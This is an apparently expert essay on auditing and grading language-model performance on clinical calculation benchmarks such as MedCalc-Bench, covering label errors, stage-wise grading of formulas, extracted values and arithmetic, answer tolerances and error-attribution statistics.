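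The albumin case shows how a cleaning step can miss the real problem. Its label is negative, so Wang and colleagues presumably removed it because its limits were reversed. If they had swapped the limits and kept the case, the false albumin value would have stayed in the reference.

Some of the failures that Wang and colleagues attribute to models are therefore probably errors in the reference answers, and GPT-4o's stepwise score of 43.6% is probably too low. It is less clear how these errors affect the 19-point drop from its outcome score to its stepwise score. A badly wrong reference answer lowers both scores, so it cannot explain the difference between them, but a wrong reference value that barely changes the final answer lowers only the stepwise score and makes the drop look larger.

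### Effects on measured accuracy

In February 2026 Ye and colleagues tested four frontier models, with web search and code, on the 887 relabelled cases. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the old labels, and the same responses scored 16 to 23 points higher against the new ones.

Part of this gain comes from credit for declining to answer cases that cannot be computed. The old labels always contain a number, so a model that correctly declined all 66 of these cases would gain 7.4 points from them alone. The new scores may also be somewhat too high, because they leave out the 160 cases on which Gemini's runs disagreed and because a tested model that makes the same errors as Gemini would be marked correct.

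The scores also confirm that models sometimes match the old labels in flagged cases. A model that matched every new label could score at most 67.8% against the old ones. One of the four models scored 69.4%, so it must have matched the old label in at least 15 flagged cases. Wrong labels probably still explain most of the gap, because the physicians agreed with the new labels much more often than with the old ones.

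### Effects on training

Developers also use benchmark labels for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model during training when its answer matches the label. To measure the effect of bad labels, Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on the same 4,593 cases with the same settings. They rewarded one copy for matching the old labels and the other for matching the new ones.

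Both copies started at 28% on the 50 physician-checked cases. Late in training, the copy with the new labels averaged 51.9% and the copy with the old labels 38.4%, a gap of 13.5 points. On all 887 relabelled cases, the gap was 8.7 points. On three other test sets (a medical exam and two later releases of MedCalc-Bench), the gap averaged about one point.

The direction is consistent, but the 13.5 points overstate the effect on a typical case because the labels disagreed strongly on all 50 cases. Ye and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 10.6 to 16.6 points, which looks too narrow for 50 patients and seems to reflect repeated tests of the same patients during training. The 887-case comparison has more patients, but its reference labels come from the same process as the new training labels, which favours the copy trained on those labels. The old labels also never reward a model for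 declining to answer, so part of the gap may come from learning when to decline.

These problems are least likely to affect the one-point gap, because neither copy trained on labels from those test sets. A large effect would also be hardest to see there, since one of the sets doesn't involve calculation.

### Later releases

The MedCalc-Bench team published versions 1.1 and 1.2 in November 2025 and opened a separate repository, MedCalc-Bench-Verified, in December. Ye and colleagues estimate that version 1.2 replaced about 70% of the original test cases and annotations. In the release notes, the team mentions bug fixes and replaced notes but doesn't explain how it chose or relabelled the cases.

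Scores from different versions are therefore hard to compare. In Ye and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.6% on the original release and 80.5% on version 1.2, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 50.7% and 65.3%. Better labels probably account for some of the difference, but the cases also changed and may have become easier. Anthropic had published scores of 54.4% for Sonnet and 47.9% for Haiku without naming the version. Both are closer to Ye and colleagues' results on the original release, so Anthropic probably used that one. A reader who compared Sonnet's 54.4% with another model's score on version 1.2 could mistake the effect of the dataset for a difference between the models.

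By October 2026 Zhong and colleagues were using version 1.0.7 of the Verified set, which has 10,538 training cases and 1,100 test cases. It includes revised labels, runnable reference code and a specification for each calculator. They avoided the original release because audits had found wrong, ambiguous and uncomputable cases in it.

The Verified set has had errors too. Krohn-Grimberghe examined 58 of its test cases that two models both got wrong even with the formula in the prompt, and attributed 19 of these failures to the reference or the grading. Ten of the 19 came from the mismatched names in APACHE II, and four from units that differed between the note and the reference. Another ten cases were too ambiguous to settle. The 19 cases make up 1.7% of the test set, but this is a minimum because the search covered only cases that both models failed. The formulas in the prompt came from the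 benchmark's own code, so a model that followed a faulty formula would have matched the faulty label, and the search would have missed the error.

### A procedure for checking references

An evaluator can combine the strengths of the three audits in five steps:

1. Test the code for each calculator against published worked examples, values on both sides of every threshold, and patients who meet one criterion at a time. A test patient with liver disease and no other illness would have exposed the misspelling in the Charlson index. Gradients of 349, 350, 499 and 500 would have exposed the APACHE II error. Zhong and colleagues test calculator programs by supplying the reference values directly, so that extraction errors can't affect the result. The same method can compare the benchmark's code with a second program that someone else has written from the original publication. Each test should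 name the version of the formula, so that nobody later "fixes" MELD-Na into MELD 3.0.

2. Recompute every case from the note and question alone, with the old label hidden. Different models are better than five runs of one model, because they are less likely to share a misreading. For stage grading, the comparison must cover the formula and every value as well as the final answer, since two wrong values can cancel out.

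3. Send disagreements to experts, together with a random sample of cases where all the labels agree. That sample is the only way to estimate how often the models and the old labels share a mistake. At least some cases need two experts working independently. If the experts find that a model has misapplied a rule, someone should check its other labels for the same calculator, as Ye and colleagues did. LLM judges can supply further cases for review. Warner and colleagues observed that some newer models know enough to correct poor reference answers. This can make a score fairer, but it hides the fault unless the judge reports that it disagrees with the reference.

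4. Keep cases that have no valid answer and label them "cannot be computed", with the reason. In the albumin case, the formula and the values for sodium, chloride and bicarbonate remain valid references. Only albumin becomes "null", and the final answer becomes "cannot be computed: no albumin". A grader can then still give credit for the values that the model read correctly.

5. Give every release a version number and list each changed case with the old label, the new label and the reason. Evaluators should report the version with every score and keep the models' responses, so that they can grade them again when labels change. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, also publishes cryptographic hashes of its test items and software. A hash is a short code that changes if the underlying file changes, so it lets evaluators confirm that two scores come from the same questions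 and the same grader.

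## Grading the formula, the values and the arithmetic

Each stage needs its own grader, which can be an LLM judge, a program or a combination of the two. One case can show how they differ. It is the 55-year-old man from Zhang and colleagues' dataset, who weighs 96 kg and has a creatinine of 417 µmol/L, or 4.72 mg/dL. With his actual weight, the Cockcroft-Gault equation gives a creatinine clearance of

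(140 − 55) × 96 ÷ (72 × 4.72) = 8160 ÷ 339.84 = 24.0 mL/min

Suppose four models each make one mistake. The first puts 417 into the equation without converting it to mg/dL. The second multiplies the result by 0.85, the factor for women. The third reads the weight as 86 kg. The fourth works out 72 × 4.72 as 349.84. Ideally, the grades would place each mistake at a single stage:

| Mistake | Answer | Formula | Values | Conversion | Arithmetic | Within 5% |
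|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unit conversion | 0.27 | Correct | Correct | Incorrect | Correct | No |
| Female factor | 20.4 | Incorrect | Correct | Correct | Correct | No |
| Weight read as 86 | 21.5 | Correct | Incorrect | Correct | Correct | No |
| 72 × 4.72 = 349.84 | 23.3 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Incorrect | Yes |

A grade based only on the final answer, with a 5% tolerance, accepts anything from 22.8 to 25.2. It would pass the fourth response and fail the other three without showing why.

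### The published judge prompts

Wang and colleagues printed the prompts for their four judges, so readers can work out how each judge would grade these responses. The prompts don't fully match the rules in the paper's text.

| Judge | What it receives | Rule in the text | Rule in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Formula from the response; library entry | Formula must be complete, with units, boundary conditions and other constraints | Any variant in the library entry is acceptable; nothing about units or boundaries |
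| Values | Values from the response; reference values | Any missing, invented or mislabelled value means failure | Extra values, different names and reasonable rounding are acceptable |
| Arithmetic | Working from the response | Tolerance depends on the number of decimals in the answer | Small rounding differences are acceptable |
| Final answer | Final answer; reference answer | Answer must match after any unit conversion | Rounding to a whole number and "reasonable computational deviations" are acceptable |

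The prompts are more lenient at every stage than the rules in the text, so an evaluator who reuses them should expect higher scores. None of the four judges receives the patient's note.

With these prompts, the first three judges would probably miss two of the four mistakes. The response that skips the unit conversion states the right formula, reports the right creatinine in µmol/L and divides correctly. The response that uses the female factor passes because the formula judge accepts the equation for either sex. Both responses would fail only on the final answer, so the grades would show that each contains a mistake but not where it is.

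Wang and colleagues also wrote a second set of prompts, each for one type of error. The prompts for unit conversion and for factors such as sex include the note, the question and a reference explanation, so those judges could catch both mistakes. But the judges label errors in responses that have already failed, and their labels don't change the stage grades.

### Comparing formulas

An LLM judge can recognise a correct formula that the model has rearranged, but so can a program, in two ways.

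The first test is symbolic. A computer algebra program such as SymPy subtracts one formula from the other and simplifies the result. The formulas are equivalent if it simplifies to zero. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), a benchmark of competition mathematics, uses this test and marks an answer wrong if SymPy can't read it. That would be too harsh for stage grading, where a model may correctly describe a formula in words. The program should instead return a third verdict, "could not read", and pass the formula to an LLM judge or a person.

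Symbolic tests can also fail on formulas that SymPy can read. According to *Overview of AI Grading of Physics Olympiad Exams* (2025), no general algorithm can decide whether two expressions are equivalent if they include trigonometric functions and exponentiation. Software relies on rules of thumb that usually work but may run for a long time. *Entropy Regularization* (2026), a paper on training language models, therefore compares answers numerically where possible and stops each symbolic check after five seconds.

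A bigger problem in medicine is that the symbolic test allows no rounding. Clinicians who measure creatinine in µmol/L often use this version of Cockcroft-Gault for men:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight × 1.23 ÷ creatinine

The exact constant is 88.4 ÷ 72, or about 1.228. Subtracting one version from the other leaves a small remainder, so the symbolic test rejects a standard formula.

The second way is to test the formulas numerically, by putting the values of several made-up patients into both and comparing the results. *CoSineVerifier* (2025), which describes a model that checks answers to science questions, recommends testing expressions at several points when the algebra is uncertain. With a margin of 0.5%, the version with 1.23 would pass because it is only 0.2% too high. The same margin would still separate the two common versions of the MDRD kidney equation, which begin with 175 and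 186 and differ by 6%.

One test patient is not enough, since the wrong sodium equation gives the right answer at a glucose of 300. The test patients must also cover every branch of the formula. For example, the 2021 CKD-EPI equation uses different exponents above and below a creatinine of 0.9 mg/dL in men. If every test patient had a higher creatinine, the test would miss a mistake in the lower branch.

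If the program compares the second model's formula only with the male equation, the result is 15% too low for every test patient, so the formula fails.

Point scores need a different comparison because they have no single equation. A program can compare the model's criteria, thresholds and points with the library's, item by item. This would catch the two mistakes Wang and colleagues give as examples: leaving recent surgery out of the Wells score and adding a family history item that doesn't exist.

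All these tests need a formula that a computer can read. If the model writes in free text, a second model can translate the formula into code for a program to test. The danger is that the second model corrects a mistake while translating, perhaps by dropping the 0.85. As a partial safeguard, the program can check that the same constants appear in the original and the translation.

### Matching the values

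A program can check extraction one field at a time. For each input the calculator needs, the program finds the model's value, converts it to the reference's unit and compares it with the reference value. Numbers should agree apart from rounding, while categories and yes-or-no findings should match exactly. Zhong and colleagues use this kind of matching and report that their best system gets 97.47% of the required values right. An evaluator can combine the field grades into one verdict for the whole case, but that verdict doesn't show which field was wrong.

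The program also has to recognise different names for the same input, and partial matching is risky. One calculator in Zhong and colleagues' system, which GPT-5.5 wrote, converts doses between steroids. It searched for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Because the longer name contains the shorter one, the calculator treated 162.935 mg of hydrocortisone as cortisone and returned 4.89 mg of dexamethasone instead of the reference value of 6.029 mg. Partial matching could cause the same mistake in a grader, which should instead look up whole names in a list of synonyms.

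A value that differs from the reference can be wrong in several ways, and an unneeded value may not be wrong at all. A grader should record these cases separately:

- **Misread:** the model gives a weight of 86 kg when the note gives 96.
- **Missing:** the calculator needs a weight and the model gives none.
- **Extra:** the model also reports the man's height or his urea, which are in the note but which this version of the equation doesn't use. This is harmless.
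- **Invented:** the model gives a value that has no basis in the note.

Wang and colleagues write in their paper that a response fails if it includes an invented value, but their prompt allows extra values. Without the note, the judge can't tell whether an extra value is real or invented.

If the model has to quote its evidence, a program can identify the kind of error by searching the note for the quotation. If the third model quotes "weight: 96 kg" and records 86, it has misread the number. If it quotes "weight: 86 kg", the search finds nothing, so the quotation is wrong. This works less well for yes-or-no criteria, which a note may leave unstated or only imply.

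Checking for empty fields does not catch every missing value. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, GPT-4o had to estimate plasma osmolality, the concentration of dissolved particles in the blood. The reference value for blood urea nitrogen was 10.9 mmol/L, but GPT-4o entered 0. A simple check would count that field as complete because it contains a number.

Units need a separate check. A grader that converts units before comparing values will accept 417 µmol/L as equal to 4.72 mg/dL, which is right for extraction. It then needs to check which number the model used in the equation. The first model used 417 where the equation needs 4.72, so it fails conversion. If the model had recorded 417 with no unit, the grader couldn't determine whether the model had misread the unit or forgotten to convert.

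Plausibility limits can also catch unit errors. *LabFactory* (2026) describes a clinical calculation system that flags inconsistent units and implausible values so that the model can extract them again. A creatinine of 417 mg/dL would be easy to flag because it is hundreds of times the normal level. In an evaluation, the grader should record the flag but leave the response unchanged.

### Checking the arithmetic

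Wang and colleagues instruct all four judges to compare the step with a gold-standard reference, but they don't give the arithmetic judge a reference. Its prompt also doesn't define a "small" rounding difference. The fourth model's 349.84 is only 3% too high, so a lenient judge might accept it.

A program can avoid this uncertainty by recalculating each line and comparing the result to the number of decimals shown.

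| Line in the fourth response | Recalculated result | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 85 × 96 = 8160 | 8160 | Correct |
| 72 × 4.72 = 349.84 | 339.84 | Incorrect |
| 8160 ÷ 349.84 = 23.3 | 23.3 | Correct |

The last line is correct because the model divided properly by the number it had.

GPT-4o made similar slips in a case that Zhang and colleagues print, in which it estimated the normal blood oxygen level of a 38-year-old lying down and sitting up. For lying down, it calculated 103.5 − 0.42 × 38 as 89.34 instead of 87.54. For sitting up, it calculated 104.2 − 0.27 × 38 as 93.78 instead of 93.94. Recalculation catches both errors. Zhang and colleagues list the case as a calculation error, although both answers are within their 5% tolerance.

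Checking each line separately still misses some mistakes. Suppose a model correctly records the weight as 96 kg but then uses 86 in the calculation, writing 85 × 86 = 7310. The recorded value and the multiplication are both correct, so both judges would pass it. The same can happen with the formula if a model states the male equation and then multiplies by 0.85 in its working.

In a second check, the program can find these mistakes by calculating the result from the model's stated formula and recorded values, then comparing it with the model's answer. A mismatch that remains after the conversion check counts as an arithmetic error.

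Missing parentheses are harder to classify. In their instructions to human annotators, Wang and colleagues treat them as a formula error in one example, where a model wrote 154 × 1 − RR instead of 154 × (1 − RR) in a heart-rhythm equation, and as an arithmetic error in another, where (A + B) × C is written as A + B × C. A consistent rule would be to score a formula error when the parentheses are missing from the stated formula, and an arithmetic error when the formula has them but the working doesn't.

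Some models write Python code instead of working through the numbers. Wang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 struggled to judge such code accurately, so they used reasoning models to judge it. Running the code in an isolated environment checks the result more directly, but someone still has to compare the formula in the code with the reference.

### Follow-through grading

The third model misread the weight as 86 kg, then correctly calculated 85 × 86 ÷ 339.84 = 21.5. If the grader expected the reference figure of 8160 in the working, the response would fail both extraction and arithmetic. Follow-through grading checks the arithmetic with the weight the model used, so the response fails only extraction, although its final answer is still wrong.

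School examiners use the same idea. In the mark scheme for its GCSE mathematics exam, which pupils in England usually take at 16, the exam board AQA (2024) defines follow-through marks as marks for "correct working following a mistake in an earlier step". These are an exception to its usual rules, under which it gives method marks for a method that could lead to the right answer, and accuracy marks only when the work follows from a correct method. Another board, Pearson (2025), allows follow-through marks only on questions whose mark scheme includes them.

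Researchers who grade language models don't all use follow-through. Zhang and colleagues treat a failure at one stage as invalidating every later stage, so the misread weight would count as a failure of extraction, conversion and calculation. Wang and colleagues are less consistent. They write that a step can be correct only if the previous step is, but their arithmetic prompt doesn't take earlier mistakes into account, and in the sodium case they mark the arithmetic correct after a wrong formula.

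A cumulative grade shows how far a response got before its first mistake, while a follow-through grade shows whether the model can do a later stage at all. A developer needs to know the latter before adding a calculator. It is better to store follow-through grades, because an evaluator can work out cumulative grades from them but can't do the reverse.

A program can apply follow-through by recalculating the answer with different combinations of formulas and values:

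| Mistake | Library formula, model's values | Model's formula, reference values | Model's formula, model's values | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unit conversion | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 0.27 |
| Female factor | 24.0 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| Weight read as 86 | 21.5 | 24.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| 72 × 4.72 = 349.84 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 23.3 |

A wrong number in the first column of results suggests an error in the values, and a wrong number in the second suggests an error in the formula. If the last two columns differ, the model made its mistake after choosing the formula and values. The program converts units automatically in the first three columns, so a missing conversion looks like an arithmetic error here. The expected answer is 88.4 times the model's answer, and 88.4 is the conversion factor, which shows that the model skipped the conversion.

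These calculations detect only mistakes that change the result, so the evaluator still needs to compare the values field by field.

Follow-through can also apply to extraction. If a model used the MDRD equation for this man, it would need his age, sex and creatinine but not his weight. A grader that required every value in the reference would penalize the model for leaving out the weight as well as for using the wrong formula. With follow-through, the grader checks only the inputs that the model's own formula needs.

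Sometimes an earlier mistake makes a later step impossible to grade. In the osmolality case, GPT-4o used zero for urea nitrogen, which reduced one term to 0 ÷ 2.8, so we can't tell from the response whether the model would have handled that term correctly. The grader should mark that step as not applicable.

The same response contains two more mistakes. GPT-4o divided the glucose by 18, as the formula requires for values in mg/dL, but the value was in mmol/L. It also gave the total as 308.78, but the numbers it wrote add up to 308.14. Zhang and colleagues list the case only as an extraction error. Follow-through grading would record all three mistakes.

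### Grading the final answer

The grader first has to find the answer. *Entropy Regularization* takes the last answer the model put in a box, or an explicit statement of the final answer if there is no box. It never uses the last number in the response as a fallback, because a number in the working could match the reference by chance. The last number also may not be the answer. If a model adds that a clearance of 24.0 falls in the range 15–29, a program that took the last number would grade 29 instead of 24.0.

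Next, the grader has to compare units. Zhang and colleagues label the man's result in mL/min/1.73 m², a unit for clearance adjusted to a standard body surface area. The Cockcroft-Gault equation gives plain mL/min, the unit Zhong and colleagues use. In their final-answer prompt, Wang and colleagues instruct the judge to convert between different units. If the judge converted here, using the man's surface area of about 2.15 m², it would turn a correct 24.0 mL/min into 19.3 and mark the answer wrong.

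A grader that ignored units completely would avoid this problem, but it would wrongly accept 24 litres a minute. The judge prompt in *CoSineVerifier* treats 16 and 16 km as the same answer. It is safer to correct the unit in the reference, name it in the question and have a program check it.

The remaining choice is the tolerance. Khandekar and colleagues allow 5% for most equations. Wang and colleagues use a stricter rule that sets the tolerance by the number of decimal places in the model's answer. An answer of 10.7 must be within 0.05 of the reference, and an answer with two or more decimal places, such as 10.65, must be within 0.005.

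Both rules produce errors on the creatinine case. Without intermediate rounding, the man's clearance is 24.03. The table compares several reasonable ways of reaching the answer with the fourth model's mistake. Its last column uses a fixed tolerance of 0.1.

| Answer | How the model reached it | 5% rule | Decimals rule | Within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.0 | Rounded the answer to one decimal | Pass | Pass | Pass |
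| 24.01 | Rounded creatinine to 4.72 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 24.07 | Used the version with 1.23 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 24.11 | Rounded creatinine to 4.7 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 23.3 | Took 72 × 4.72 as 349.84 | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The 5% rule passes the wrong answer, and the decimals rule fails three reasonable ones. The decimals rule also favors answers with fewer digits. If two models both rounded the creatinine to 4.72, the one that reported 24.0 would pass and the one that reported 24.01 would fail. Pearson's mark scheme has a category for an "answer which rounds to" a figure that examiners choose in advance, so extra digits don't make the test stricter.

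A strict tolerance also requires very accurate reference answers. The exact conversion in the steroid case is 162.935 × 0.75 ÷ 20, or 6.11 mg, but the reference is 6.029. A program gets 6.029 if it first rounds 0.75 ÷ 20 from 0.0375 to 0.037. Krohn-Grimberghe lists intermediate rounding in this calculator among the benchmark's faults. The exact answer would pass the 5% rule but fail the decimals rule.

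It is unclear how strictly Wang and colleagues graded final answers in practice. Their case study and their prompt for rounding errors use the strict decimals rule, but their final-answer prompt accepts whole numbers. The instructions for human annotators mention an earlier check of the final answer, so Wang and colleagues may have applied the decimals rule in a separate step. Those instructions also give a tolerance of 0.05 for 10.6512, ten times the tolerance given in the text. Some of GPT-4o's 19-point drop could therefore come from the tolerance rather than from grading the stages.

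No single tolerance suits every calculator. A margin of 0.005 is 0.02% of this man's clearance but more than 1% of a QTc interval of 0.42 seconds. A percentage margin can be too narrow near zero, because 5% of 0.2 is only 0.01. *AgentMath* (2025), on training models to use tools in mathematics, accepts differences of up to 1.0, which would allow any answer from zero to 1.42 seconds for that QTc. The judge in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) rejects 6.28318 as a match for 2π. That exactness makes sense for proofs, but clinical measurements are already rounded.

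Setting the tolerance separately for each calculator works better. The evaluator can run the reference code with each kind of rounding a careful person might use and see how much the results vary. For this man they range from 24.01 to 24.11, so a tolerance of 0.1 works in the table. The evaluator should repeat this for patients with high and low results, because the effect of rounding changes with the size of the result.

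## Turning stage grades into scores

An evaluator who has four grades for every response can summarize them with any of three statistics, each measuring something different.

The plain pass rate of a stage is the share of all cases in which the model got that stage right. It measures how good the model is at the stage overall. Conditional correctness (CC) is the share of cases in which a stage is right, among those where every earlier stage was right. A developer can use it to see how often the stage would still fail once everything before it works. First-error attribution (FE) covers only the failed cases and shows where the failures begin. Wang and colleagues define the last two as follows:

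CC of a stage = P(this stage is right | all earlier stages are right)

FE of a stage = P(all earlier stages are right and this one is wrong | the case failed)

A case has failed if any of its four grades is wrong.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and follow-through grading gives these results:

| Cases | Formula | Values | Arithmetic | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
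| 14 | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 12 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 8 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 2 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 8 | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 6 | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

The three statistics describe this model quite differently:

| Statistic | Formula | Values | Arithmetic | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pass rate | 64% | 82% | 82% | 52% |
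| Conditional correctness | 64% (64 of 100) | 87.5% (56 of 64) | 89.3% (50 of 56) | 100% (50 of 50) |
| First-error attribution | 72% (36 of 50) | 16% (8 of 50) | 12% (6 of 50) | 0% |

The model got the arithmetic wrong in 18 of the 100 cases, but arithmetic accounts for 12% of failures. Someone who saw only the second figure might decide that a calculator isn't worth adding.

### Accuracy as a product

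A case is correct if the formula is right, the values are right given a right formula, and so on through the stages. By the chain rule of probability, overall accuracy is therefore the product of the four conditional rates:

accuracy = CC(formula) × CC(values) × CC(arithmetic) × CC(answer)

For the invented model, this is 0.64 × 0.875 × 0.893 × 1, or 50%. The rule holds whether or not mistakes at different stages are related, but multiplying plain pass rates works only if the mistakes are unrelated. Here, multiplying the first three plain pass rates gives 0.64 × 0.82 × 0.82, or 43%, which is too low because the model's mistakes tend to occur in the same cases.

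First-error attribution follows from the same quantities:

FE = (share of cases with all earlier stages right) × (1 − CC) ÷ (1 − accuracy)

The attribution rate for the values is 0.64 × 0.125 ÷ 0.50, or 16%. Every failed case has exactly one first error, so the four attribution rates add up to 100%.

When the model correctly declines to calculate, its arithmetic grade is "not applicable". If the evaluator drops these cases from one stage only, the product of the conditional pass rates no longer equals the accuracy. The simplest approach is to count a correct refusal as a pass in the conditional rates and exclude it from the plain pass rate for arithmetic.

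### Checking the published figures

These identities let readers check published results. Wang and colleagues report 92.66% formula correctness and 64.68% accuracy for a pipeline that looks up the formula and runs the calculation as code. So 7.34% of cases fail at the formula and 35.32% fail overall. Because the formula is the first stage, it should account for 7.34 ÷ 35.32, or 20.78%, of the failures, which matches the reported figure. The pipeline got 608 of 940 cases right and failed 332, 69 of them at the formula.

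The same check resolves a contradiction about the version without formula lookup. According to the text, its conditional correctness for the formula fell to 7.34%, but the accompanying table has 46.49%. The table is right, because its figure and the reported accuracy of 25.64% give an attribution rate of 53.51 ÷ 74.36, or 71.96%, which matches the reported rate. The 7.34% is probably the full pipeline's failure rate, copied into the wrong sentence.

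The arithmetic figures are inconsistent with the reported accuracy. For the full pipeline, conditional correctness is 97.82% and first-error attribution is 3.23%. For each case that first fails at arithmetic, about 44.9 cases pass it with no earlier errors (97.82 ÷ 2.18), and there are about 31.0 failures of all kinds (1 ÷ 0.0323). Even if all 44.9 had the right final answer, accuracy would be only 44.9 ÷ (44.9 + 31.0), or 59.2%. The reported accuracy is more than five points higher. For the version without code, conditional correctness is 76.52% and attribution is 31.88%. The same calculation limits accuracy to 51.0%, but the reported figure is 53.09%.

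The gap can't be due to rounding. Ten of the full pipeline's 332 failures would be 3.01% and eleven would be 3.31%, so no whole number of cases gives 3.23%.

This is probably because the accuracy figures come from one judge and the arithmetic figures from another. In the main text, Wang and colleagues attribute the arithmetic figures to DeepSeek-V3, but an appendix lists the same figures under DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They used reasoning models to judge code, but they name DeepSeek-chat as the evaluator for the main pipeline. The appendix also gives arithmetic figures from GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini as judges. Neither set matches 332 failures, which is to be expected if each judge failed a different number of cases. Wang and colleagues don't report the overall accuracy under each of these judges, so this explanation remains a guess.

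Because of the mismatch, readers can't tell from the published figures how many of the 263 failures remaining after the formula stage began with the values, the arithmetic or the final answer. An evaluator can avoid this problem by publishing the number of cases with each pattern of grades, as in the first table above, separately for each judge.

### Independent grades and dependent stages

Wang and colleagues describe their stage grades as independent, but under their rule a step can be correct only if the previous one was. The rule changes only the plain pass rates. Conditional correctness and first-error attribution ignore everything after the first failure, and one failure makes the whole case incorrect, so both statistics and the accuracy are the same with or without the rule. For the invented model, the rule would lower the arithmetic pass rate from 82% to 50%, and that rate would no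 longer measure how well the model does arithmetic.

The rule also makes more sense for some stages than for others. A model can't get the right result from the wrong formula except by luck, but it can read a creatinine value correctly without knowing any formula. So there is no strong reason to put the formula before the values, and the order affects the results. If the values came first, they would account for 36% of the invented model's failures instead of 16%, and the formula would account for 52% instead of 72%. An evaluator should therefore state the order along with the attribution rates.

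### Counting only the first error

Khandekar and colleagues count only the earliest error in each wrong answer because a model with the wrong equation is unlikely to extract the right set of values. A second error may therefore just be a consequence of the first. This rule avoids counting one mistake twice, but it can hide separate weaknesses.

In their results for Llama 3 8B with no solved example in the prompt, the first error was a wrong formula or rule in 60% of all cases, a wrong value in 11% and wrong arithmetic in 13%. With a solved example, formula errors fell to 25% and arithmetic errors rose to 29%. The example also raised the share of cases that reached the arithmetic stage without an earlier error from about 29% to 58%. Arithmetic failed in about 50% of those cases, compared with 45% without the example, so the example probably didn't make the model much worse at arithmetic. Conditional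 correctness would have shown that the model was already weak at arithmetic without the example.

First-error counts can also overstate the benefit of fixing a stage. In the invented example, the formula is the first error in 36 cases, but supplying the right formula would raise accuracy by only 14 points, because the other 22 cases also have a wrong value or an arithmetic mistake. That would leave 18 failures from values and 18 from arithmetic.

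Weaker models often make more than one error in a response. When Wang and colleagues labelled every type of error in Llama 3.1 8B's step-by-step responses, they recorded 2,460 errors. The model's accuracy implies about 867 failed responses, so each had nearly three types of error on average. This overstates the number of separate mistakes, since a missing factor for sex can count as both a formula error and an adjustment error. Counting only the first error would have kept just one label per failed response.

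Many researchers who study other kinds of reasoning also stop at the first error. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) ignores later errors because they may depend on the first, and *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) discards every step after it. According to *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), the correctness of later steps is "ill-defined" after an error. It therefore labels the whole solution up to each step, and labels it as wrong from the first error onward.

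That approach suits a proof, in which each step builds on the last, better than a clinical calculation, where follow-through grading can still assess the later stages. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, falls between these two approaches. A step that only restates an earlier error can still count as correct, but one that uses the error to reach a conclusion is wrong and usually gets the original error's label. An evaluator of clinical calculations could similarly record both a follow-through grade and the source of any inherited error.

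First-error counting also works poorly for models that correct themselves. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) counts a later step as correct if it repairs the mistake or starts a sound new approach. If a model writes the wrong equation and then replaces it, the formula grade should depend on the equation it finally used.

Even a clear first error may not be the cause of the wrong answer. Suppose a model misreads a patient's height, which doesn't affect the result in this case, and then makes a large multiplication error. First-error attribution attributes the failure to the values, although the multiplication made the answer wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a study of physics solutions, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) deliberately record the first false step instead of the most harmful one, because they consider judgements about cause less reliable.

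The opposite can happen when a grader misses the source of an error. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) argues that in arithmetic, mathematical and medical reasoning, the first visible inconsistency may come after the real mistake. For example, if the formula judge accepts the female version of Cockcroft-Gault for a man, first-error attribution assigns the formula error to the final answer.

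### Newman's error analysis

Mathematics teachers faced the same problem decades earlier. In the mid-1970s Anne Newman, an Australian language educator, developed an interview to find out why pupils got written questions wrong. The interviewer asks the pupil to read the question aloud, explain what it means, choose a method, work it out and write down the answer. Ellerton and Clements (1992), in *Implications of Newman Research for the Issue of "What Is Basic in School Mathematics?"*, call these stages reading, comprehension, transformation, process skills and encoding. Newman called them a hierarchy because failure at any stage prevents a satisfactory solution, unless the pupil reaches one by chance through faulty reasoning.

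Most studies that use the method classify each error by the first stage at which the pupil failed. Newman's first study covered 124 low-achieving sixth-graders, and 47% of their errors came before any calculation. Across five later studies in Asia and Papua New Guinea, the figure was over 60%. Ellerton and Clements argue that schools put too much emphasis on arithmetic and too little on the language of mathematics.

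The results show that many pupils need help before they start calculating. They are weaker evidence that those pupils could do the arithmetic, because the interview records nothing about it after an earlier error. The researcher Casey changed the procedure in 1978 to address this. White's *A Revaluation of Newman's Error Analysis* explains that Casey's interviewers noted each error and then helped the pupil past it, so one question could reveal several errors. White points out that this makes the results hard to compare with Newman's. Likewise, a language-model study that counts every error can't be compared directly with one that counts only the first.

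Newman also had a category for carelessness, which Ellerton and Clements place outside the hierarchy because a careless slip can happen at any stage. Interviewers check for slips by having the pupil try the question again, and evaluators can do much the same by running a model several times on each case. Choosing the wrong formula every time suggests missing knowledge, while choosing it in one run out of five may be a slip.

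### Errors that cancel

Newman's exception for faulty reasoning that happens to work also applies to clinical calculations. For the 55-year-old man whose creatinine clearance is 24.0 mL/min, the numerator should be (140 − 55) × 96 = 8160. A model that misreads his age as 40 and also applies the female factor of 0.85 would calculate (140 − 40) × 96 × 0.85, which is also 8160, so its final answer would be correct despite both errors.

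Correcting only one of these mistakes would make the answer worse. If a developer supplied the male equation and the model still read the age as 40, the result would be 28.2. Improving formula selection could therefore slightly lower a model's outcome-only score.

The invented example includes two such cases, with wrong formulas and values but right answers. Outcome-only grading counts them as correct and gives the model 52%, while Wang and colleagues' rule counts them as failures and gives it 50%. Such cases also affect first-error attribution. Wang and colleagues' failures include right answers with faulty working, but Khandekar and colleagues classify only wrong answers, so their percentages have different denominators even where the stages have similar names.

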